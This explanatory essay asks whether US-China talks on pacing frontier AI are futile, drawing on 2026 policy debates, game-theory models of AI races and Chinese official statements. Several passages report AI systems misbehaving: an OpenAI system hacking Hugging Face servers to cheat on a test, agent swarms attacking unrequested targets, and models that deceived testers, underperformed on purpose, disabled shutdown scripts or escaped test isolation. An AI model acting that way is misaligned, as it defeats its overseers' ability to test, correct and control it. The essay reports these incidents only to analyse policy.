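# Is US-China cooperation on AI limits futile if one side will race regardless?

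## The objection and what it assumes

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. During 2026 a growing number of people in the American AI industry, including the heads of several leading companies, argued that these systems were improving faster than anyone could make them safe, and that developers ought to slow down. The most common reply, which concerns China, is that a country that slows down while its rival presses on gives up its lead (the number of months by which its best AI systems are ahead of the other's), and someone else builds the dangerous systems anyway. If that is right, talks between Washington and Beijing on limiting AI look futile, because at least one of the two will race, meaning it will develop frontier AI as fast as possible and accept more danger in order to lead.

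The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out the reasoning in four steps, as logic he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety:

1. The United States must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Thompson was reporting this argument rather than defending it, and he went on to interview a dozen specialists on China and AI. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, and step 1 only makes that conclusion bad news. People who agree on almost nothing else can therefore accept steps 2 and 3. Someone who expects AI to escape human control can conclude from them that nobody can prevent it, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can treat them as a reason to keep developing AI.

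American politicians who use the argument mostly use it as a reason not to slow AI development. On 13 September 2026 President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN the same day, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He objected to Congress forcing companies to slow down, but not to companies choosing to do so, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, had said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must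 Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes Bessent but argues for the opposite course.

The idea is older than these speeches. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it through the technology industry. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration to tell him that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. American companies reason about one another in the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can risk slowing down alone. A government can in principle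 solve this problem among its own companies by law, but no authority above the United States and China can do the same for them.

### The letter and the essay behind the debate

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). "Pacing" became the usual word in the debate for deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI without halting it.

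The signatories were worried about the automation of AI research, which the leading companies believed could be close, according to the text reprinted in the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Once AI systems build better AI systems, progress may speed itself up, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signatories wanted the means of slowing down ready in case they became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they left open how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the number of signatures later passed 1,300.

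The letter came a week after news that an OpenAI system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. Doubt about Beijing followed almost at once. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) thought the more interesting question was whether China would listen, and saw no sign so far that it wanted to.

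Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the case further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers by studying them. He gave two reasons why it now made sense. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of AI agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

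His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

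Amodei accepts much of the objection. According to the summary of the later part of the essay in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he holds that democracies can slow down by themselves only by as much as the American lead over China. If US companies slow down by more than that, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he regards as a serious danger to national security. This claim is weaker than Thompson's step 2 because it leaves the United States some room to slow down without China.

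Amodei wants tighter controls on chips to enlarge that room. Specialised chips provide most of the compute, or computing power, used to train and run AI systems, and Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, block Chinese access to data centres through remote rental, and protect AI companies from theft. He also wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, which lets a follower copy part of a leader's progress. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible" and notes that he and Trump agree on keeping China behind.

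So the essay calls for the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, treats this as a tension that Amodei never resolves. The two aims are compatible in one respect, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. But the measures that lengthen the lead may also make step 3 true. China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a plan for containment, and a government that believes its rival wants to contain it has less reason to restrain itself. Two months later, Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again called for coordination with China alongside firm export controls (the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines). It also rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

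### Three meanings of "will race regardless"

Step 3 is a prediction about what China will do, without a reason for it. A government might keep racing for at least three reasons, and the right response depends on which one applies.

A government might prefer both sides racing to both sides showing restraint, meaning a slower pace or a limit on frontier AI for the sake of safety. Game theorists call this deadlock. No agreement on restraint can attract such a government, however well it is drafted and inspected, because the government does not want restraint. That would change only if it came to value the prize less or fear the danger more. Trump's slogan fits deadlock, since if winning AI means winning everything, almost any risk looks worth taking. Some specialists doubt that the prize is so large. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Thompson interviewed,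 accepts that the two countries face a real dilemma but doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long before the lead turns into military domination.

A government might also race out of distrust. It would most prefer mutual restraint, but it dreads restraining itself alone, and it expects its rival to cheat or never start holding back. This is an assurance game. The government's decision to race depends entirely on what it expects of its rival, so "regardless" is the wrong word. Good evidence that the rival is slowing down would be enough to change its course, so even modest cooperation is very valuable if it supplies that evidence.

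The remaining possibility is a commitment problem. Both governments would gain from an agreement and might sign one in good faith, but everyone knows in advance that at least one would later have reason to break it. In the simplest case, the prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Reassurance fails here because a government confident of its rival's restraint would have even more to gain by cheating. Verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping the agreement, can work when combined with terms that limit how much a cheat gains before being discovered.

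The everyday version of the objection conflates deadlock with the prisoner's dilemma. In both, a government without an agreement races whatever its rival does, so observers cannot tell from the racing alone which situation it is in. But in deadlock at least one party gains nothing from an agreement, while in the prisoner's dilemma both parties want one and have difficulty ensuring that both comply. "Cooperation is futile" follows from "China will race whatever we do" only if the situation is deadlock or involves a commitment problem that no feasible inspection could solve.

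Bessent's remark shows how hard it is to tell from public statements which case applies. The Center for American Progress points out that it has a hopeful reading, that Chinese cooperation would change the American calculation, and a gloomy one, that nothing would. The gloomy reading describes deadlock in Washington. A Chinese official could also make Thompson's four-step argument with the countries swapped: China cannot slow down unless America does, and America's president has opposed calls to slow down, its Treasury secretary has ruled out a pause, and the Speaker of its House rejects a moratorium imposed by Congress. The Center suspects that the Chinese Communist Party thinks the greatest danger of an uncontrollable AI comes from an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If so, step 3 worries Beijing at least as much as it worries Washington.

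The two governments may also be in different positions. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that has four possible outcomes: both sides pause; both race; both would like to pause but fear the other will exploit them; or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The objection that one side will race regardless is about the last case, in which one side's eagerness is enough to prevent mutual restraint.

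### What cooperation can mean

The objection also assumes that cooperation means a mutual slowdown. Current proposals range from a hotline to inspectors in data centres, and cheating by one side would do much more damage under some than under others.

| Form of cooperation | What the two sides would do | What one side loses if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Tell each other quickly when an AI system escapes control or attacks outsiders | A warning that it would not have had anyway |
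| Sharing test methods | Exchange ways of finding dangerous abilities in models and of keeping models under control | Some safety knowledge, given away for nothing |
| Parallel domestic rules | Regulate their own developers along similar lines, without a binding promise | Whatever speed its own rules cost |
| Coordinated pacing | Slow the improvement of frontier AI together, on agreed terms | Part or all of its lead, or of its chance to catch up |
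| Verified cap on training | Accept a ceiling on the training of new models and let the other side check it | Potentially the whole contest, if the violation stays hidden for long enough |

The objection has almost no force against warnings and shared test methods, even if both governments are in deadlock. Neither measure slows anyone down, and two governments determined to race can both still want to avoid runaway AI systems. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. In the same report, the Center recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might gain by doing so alone, since Chinese developers who used the research would be less likely to lose control of their own models. That holds only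 for safety research that does not also make models more capable, and it is not always clear which research meets that condition.

Parallel domestic rules are a mixed case. A country can keep a rule that slows it only slightly, such as a duty to test models before release, even if its rival refuses to copy it. A rule that delays it by many months is subject to Amodei's limit. Writers disagree about how many months the United States could lose, and some challenge step 2 on this point. *America First*, a newsletter essay, observes that the need for coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake, and asks whether the United States could pace its development alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, concludes that the United States has more room to slow down than people commonly think, because Chinese companies make part of their progress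 by following American ones.

The objection is strongest against coordinated pacing and a cap on training. Amodei's ladder of possible agreements with China reflects this. It rises from bans on particular dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, through testing for acute risks, a global standards body and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to a broad limit on the overall rate of progress. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks that an agreement must either come with strong verification or be so limited that a breach would not give the side that cheated an overwhelming military advantage, and that the broad limit is by far the hardest to reach because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

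An ambitious agreement may be less fragile than a modest one. If the obstacle is a commitment problem, an informal understanding to slow down together is the arrangement most vulnerable to cheating, because each side gives up speed without knowing whether the other has done the same. A cap with inspectors demands more, but if the inspections work, each side can tell whether the other is complying. This is one reason to do the technical preparation early. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures, before either government has decided whether it wants a limit.

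## When racing is the best choice whatever the rival does

Whether a government will race regardless depends on how it ranks four possible outcomes. Suppose that it can choose racing or restraint, and that its rival has the same choice. Game theorists give each outcome a letter:

- T ("temptation"): the government races while its rival shows restraint.
- R ("reward"): both show restraint.
- P ("punishment"): both race.
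- S ("sucker's payoff"): the government shows restraint while its rival races.

The government compares T with R if the rival holds back, and P with S if the rival races. If T is greater than R and P is greater than S, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both conditions hold in two of the three games.

| Game | Ranking | Is racing best whatever the rival does? | What an agreement could offer |
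|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Yes | Nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Yes | A better outcome for both, if something stops each from cheating |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | No, only if the rival races | A better outcome for both, once each believes the other |

Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in how each side ranks mutual racing (P) against mutual restraint (R). Seeking an agreement is pointless in principle only in deadlock, where both sides prefer mutual racing.

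*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the structure of a prisoner's dilemma to the familiar warning that "they" will build it if "we" do not, but disputes the comparison. The usual case for racing may not need that structure. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). One is that somebody else is racing or is likely to. In deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if nobody else were likely to, so anyone whose case depends on a rival racing is describing an assurance game.

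### How beliefs about danger change the game

The numbers in this example are invented. Leading in AI is worth 100 to a government and trailing is worth 20. If both sides race, each has an even chance of leading, so racing is worth 60 on average. Mutual restraint is worth only 55 because the benefits of AI arrive later. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone, so multiplying each of these values by the chance of avoiding one accounts for the danger.

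| Chance of catastrophe if one side races / if both race | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 100 | 55 | 60 | 20 | Deadlock |
| 10% / 20% | 90 | 55 | 48 | 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% / 60% | 50 | 55 | 24 | 10 | Assurance game |

The values of winning and losing are the same in every row, and only the danger changes. A government acts on the danger it believes in, so a change of belief is enough to move it from one game to another. Two officials who agree on what AI supremacy is worth can disagree about whether talks are pointless because one puts the risk at zero and the other at 20%.

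With these payoffs, deadlock ends once the danger from mutual racing passes about 8%, but the assurance game begins only when the danger from a single racer passes 45%. Between those points, an agreement would help both sides but each would still have reason to break it, so modest evidence of danger isn't enough to make an agreement safe to trust.

Even in the assurance game, a government needs some confidence in its rival. Let q be the probability that the rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth qR + (1−q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1−q)P. Restraint is the better choice when

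q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A government loses P − S by holding back while its rival races, and gains R − T by holding back when its rival does too. In the last row of the table these are 14 and 5, so the government needs to be about 74% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so is the better choice. Most governments would not be that sure of an adversary without some evidence.

The greater the danger, the less sure the government has to be. At 46% and 56%, just inside the assurance game, it would have to be 94% sure, but at 70% and 80%, only 19%. A country that expects to do tolerably well in second place can also accept more doubt about its rival's good faith. If trailing were worth 40 instead of 20, and mutual racing therefore averaged 70 before allowing for danger, the 74% in the original case would fall to 62%.

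### The security dilemma and the Manhattan trap

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the problem of mutual fear in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so two states that both want only security can arm against each other. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. It eases when a state can survive being cheated, since it can then risk cooperating first. In the formula above, the gap between P and S is smaller when being cheated does less harm.

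General-purpose AI looks bad on Jervis's second test because hospitals and armies use the same models and chips. It also looks bad on the first test if the first country to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) could disarm everyone else. Many people base the case for racing on this premise, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses it to argue against racing.

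They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these premises they derive three dangers for the state that races.

The first risk is war. A system that can overcome nuclear deterrence threatens the survival of every rival, so a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state avoids this risk only if the rival doesn't realize what superintelligence means, if the racing state can keep an enormous project secret, or if the rival thinks it might win the race itself. In the last case, the race is so close that neither side has time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

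The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive lead probably also requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers less time to learn how to control it.

The third is political. Whoever controls the system in the winning country also has a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

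Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their conclusion depends on what they assume states want. A state that cares only about survival gains no more from winning than from mutual restraint, so any real danger in racing makes R (the payoff from mutual restraint) higher than T (the payoff from racing while the rival holds back). A state that wants dominance for its own sake has a higher T and may still face a prisoner's dilemma.

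Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) With those payoffs, a government would need only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice, which fits their claim that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

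Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build the system if the United States stops, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as its own destruction. It therefore builds, and would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. Katzke and Futerman would add the dangers of war and domestic tyranny to the 10%, which would lower the confidence needed to stop, but nobody knows by how much. The argument that imperfect inspection is enough therefore depends on the estimate of how bad the race would be.

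### Cutting corners by degrees

Real developers seldom face a clean choice between racing and restraint. More often they decide how much testing to skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of that decision, and much later work starts from it. It runs as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
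2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can win by taking fewer of them.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and another team's success 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

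Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and the cut makes those wins slightly more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

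Under the formula, if μ = 2 and enmity is total, two teams will choose complete safety without any agreement. Five teams will choose a safety level of 0.4, and disaster will follow 60% of the time. The risk in this model rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as μ grows, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

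A team that learns it is weak is unlikely to win by being careful, so it takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leading team can see the team behind it and cuts its own precautions until that team no longer gains by cutting further. The leader's safety level falls as the gap narrows. Halving enmity reduces the two risks to 19% and 23%. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge.

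This complicates the case for more openness between Washington and Beijing, though perhaps less than it first appears to. The teams in the model learn about each other's ability, but they have no agreement, so they can't learn whether a rival is keeping one. An inspector who confirms that a rival's training run stayed below a ceiling gives a government a reason to hold back, but if the inspector also reveals that the rival is two months behind, the government may have a reason to hurry.

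### What the newer models add

Researchers have since changed most of the assumptions in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects investment in safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race over a risky technology in which competitors learn more by waiting.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites both papers and adds change over time. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at its own constant speed, g, and AI can advance at a speed of at most 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

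The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms are in deadlock. They race, and they cannot settle into permanent pacing because they do better racing together than pacing together. Between that point and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game. Above (1−g)α, racing for ever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

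With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the maximum speed of AI, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research runs at 0.9 of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. So faster safety research can turn a race that nobody wants to stop into one that both sides would be willing to slow, even if the technology is no more dangerous than before. A firm gives up less by waiting for safety research when the wait is shorter.

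There is no prisoner's dilemma in this version because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can respond before falling behind. If firms can hide their progress for long enough, a firm that starts racing builds a lasting lead before its rival notices, and pacing can fail in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

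Another paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, deals almost directly with a rival that will race regardless. In it, two firms would each stop if the other did, but neither is certain that its rival is rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. The race can therefore end badly even when both firms are rational, because each thinks the other might be crazy.

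The four-outcome model that The New Indian Express described comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In the model, a state can pause, or race and accept a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The most important number is the ratio of the harm from losing control of AI to the value of winning safely. By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest will each race whatever the other does if this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

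These boundaries depend considerably on the assumptions. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty, which makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race, lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. They also change when the states are unequal. If one state would win four times out of five when both pause, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53% by racing while the leader pauses. It will race whatever the leader does until losing control is about 3.1 times as bad as a safe win is good. People who expect China to exploit an American pause have this situation in mind, and in the model they are right as long as the laggard does not fear losing control very much.

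Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control is growing. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed it. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because most of it comes from Western countries and President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

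Their model also cannot represent deadlock, because in it mutual pausing always beats mutual racing. If both states pause, neither loses anything by the delay, and one of them still ends up with superintelligence, only more safely. *Racing to the Precipice* cannot represent deadlock either, because each team's chance of winning is the same whether all the teams take full precautions or all take none. Neither model can therefore be used to answer someone who thinks that Beijing or Washington simply wants advanced AI as soon as possible. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing can be, because in it delay reduces the firms' profits, and deadlock does occur when the danger is low.

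Whether a bigger catastrophe deters racing at all is also disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that it may not, because if a disaster would strike both sides whoever caused it, the danger does not affect either side's decision to race.

Suppose a rival is certain to race, and joining it adds nothing to the danger. Under the invented payoffs, racing is worth 60 times the chance of survival and restraint is worth 20 times the same chance, so racing is worth three times as much whether that chance is 99% or 1%. The danger affects the decision only if a government thinks its own restraint would make catastrophe less likely or persuade the rival to stop. Root (2026) is more hopeful, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential and systemic risks to a game between states could create conditions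 for cooperation.

### A government that does not see the danger

None of this helps much against a government that thinks the danger is small. If Beijing puts the risk at zero, it prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint (the top row of the payoff table). An American government that puts the risk at 50% or 60% is in an assurance game, but it knows that China will race. It can expect a payoff of 24 if it races too and 10 if it holds back, so it races, even though it would much prefer mutual restraint. If the White House were sceptical of the danger and the Politburo feared it, China would face the same choice.

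A government that fully believes in the danger can still be in deadlock if it thinks the danger comes only from the other side. Suppose it considers its own AI perfectly safe, gives its rival's a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and expects to win a mutual race 60% of the time. Mutual racing is then worth 64 to it (60% of 100, plus 40% of 10), more than the 55 it would get from mutual restraint. Warnings about dangerous AI will not move such a government towards an agreement, and may make it race harder, because it thinks the safest outcome is to win. Americans who trust their own companies and distrust Chinese ones can reason this way. So can Chinese officials who expect the disaster to come from an American company, as the Center for American Progress suspects they do.

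However, a small doubt about its own engineers or its lead would take the government out of deadlock. With an even chance of winning, for example, mutual racing would be worth 55, the same as restraint. An accident at one of its own companies might create both doubts at once.

A government could also be afraid enough to hold back alone. If one country racing creates a 50% risk, a second would have to raise the risk above 83% before holding back became the better response to a rival that races. Few people who take the danger seriously think a second competitor adds that much. On these numbers, the objection is correct about a rival in deadlock, and the remaining dispute is whether either government is in that position.

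### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player, but American companies race one another as well as China, and Chinese companies also race one another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once an industry has more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A country may therefore seem to have chosen to race when its government has only failed to stop its companies from doing something each of them regrets. Roussel and colleagues add that elections can also encourage racing, because a president may prefer a visible lead before the next vote to a safer world ten years later.

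Several of the models also treat the contest as a single decision, as the payoff example does. Rivals that face the same choice year after year can respond to cheating by racing again, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to the Precipice* and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also leave out copying, because they assume that a competitor's progress does not depend on anyone else's. If followers copy leaders, as ChinaTalk concluded Chinese companies do, a leader that holds back alone loses less than these models imply, and one that races alone passes some of its gains to its followers.

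The last omission is each side's uncertainty about the other's fears. Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would be equally bad for both states, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. In practice, each government makes its own estimate of the danger and has to guess at its rival's. Even if Chinese leaders were privately terrified of losing control of AI, their fear would not reassure Washington if it believed they were not worried at all.

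## What Chinese officials and experts say about AI risk and slowing down

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech on AI's promise and risks. He called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems so that AI would always remain under human control.

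In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says she knows of no time before this speech when Xi spoke specifically about losing control of AI. He raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but he was talking about future technologies in general. The wording matters because Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which can mean anything from political control to a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong. She is less sure that Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its makers intended.

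Xi urged countries to seize a historic opportunity, encouraged open source, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not suggest that anyone should slow down. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a runaway horse and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo of encouraging Chinese statements collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. However, a government can want a stop button for emergencies while developing AI as fast as it can.

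Immediately after his call for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Beijing commonly makes about American export controls. Other Chinese officials have since also paired a commitment to safety with a grievance against Washington.

### What Framework 3.0 covers

On 14 September, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a more detailed statement, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

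The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, the subject of the American employees' letter, and says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. In the English version that MIRI quotes, it says that whether the speed and direction of this improvement will outrun human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance".

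In its list of risks, TC260 says that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports that some models refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, while others recognised that they were being tested and performed badly on purpose. It also cites reports that models trying to raise their test scores escaped from isolation and broke into real systems outside. This last description matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but the box names no company or country.

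These passages call for vigilance, which falls well short of limiting how fast AI is developed. TC260's principles call promoting innovation the "first priority", although the committee also wants research into common norms for catastrophic risks. Its list of risks includes countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, finds that the Chinese list covers the disasters Americans worry about and many other risks, including threats to the state's ideological security. If Washington proposes talks on AI safety, Chinese negotiators can raise American chip controls as a safety issue, because the Chinese list counts such controls as a risk.

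Beijing's concern predates the September debate. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the previous year's edition.

### Fear of American AI

In the first half of September, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned in an article for a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security.

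China's security services have become alert to AI risk, and people sometimes cite the article as a sign of this, but the risk Chen described comes from a hostile power with better hacking tools. China could respond by building stronger defences or equally strong models of its own. A security minister also has an institutional interest in warning about foreign threats.

Defence Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin had made a similar argument in March. He said people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* adds that he mentioned *The Terminator* and objected to countries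 using a lead in AI to pursue absolute military dominance.

Chen's and Jiang's remarks are compatible with deadlock, since a government that fears only its rival's AI still wants to win. Remarks by Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, are less compatible with it. On 1 September she urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, and in The Standard's account she did not confine the problem to American models. Researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August.

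### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Amodei published his essay calling for pacing on Saturday 12 September. On Sunday, a *Global Times* editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. When asked about the essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

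In the remarks that the Associated Press quotes, Guo did not say whether AI should develop more slowly, though many people took them as a refusal to slow down. Those hostile remarks answered a question about an essay that asked for tighter chip controls. He was much milder on Tuesday, when reporters asked him about the warnings coming from American AI researchers. He said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

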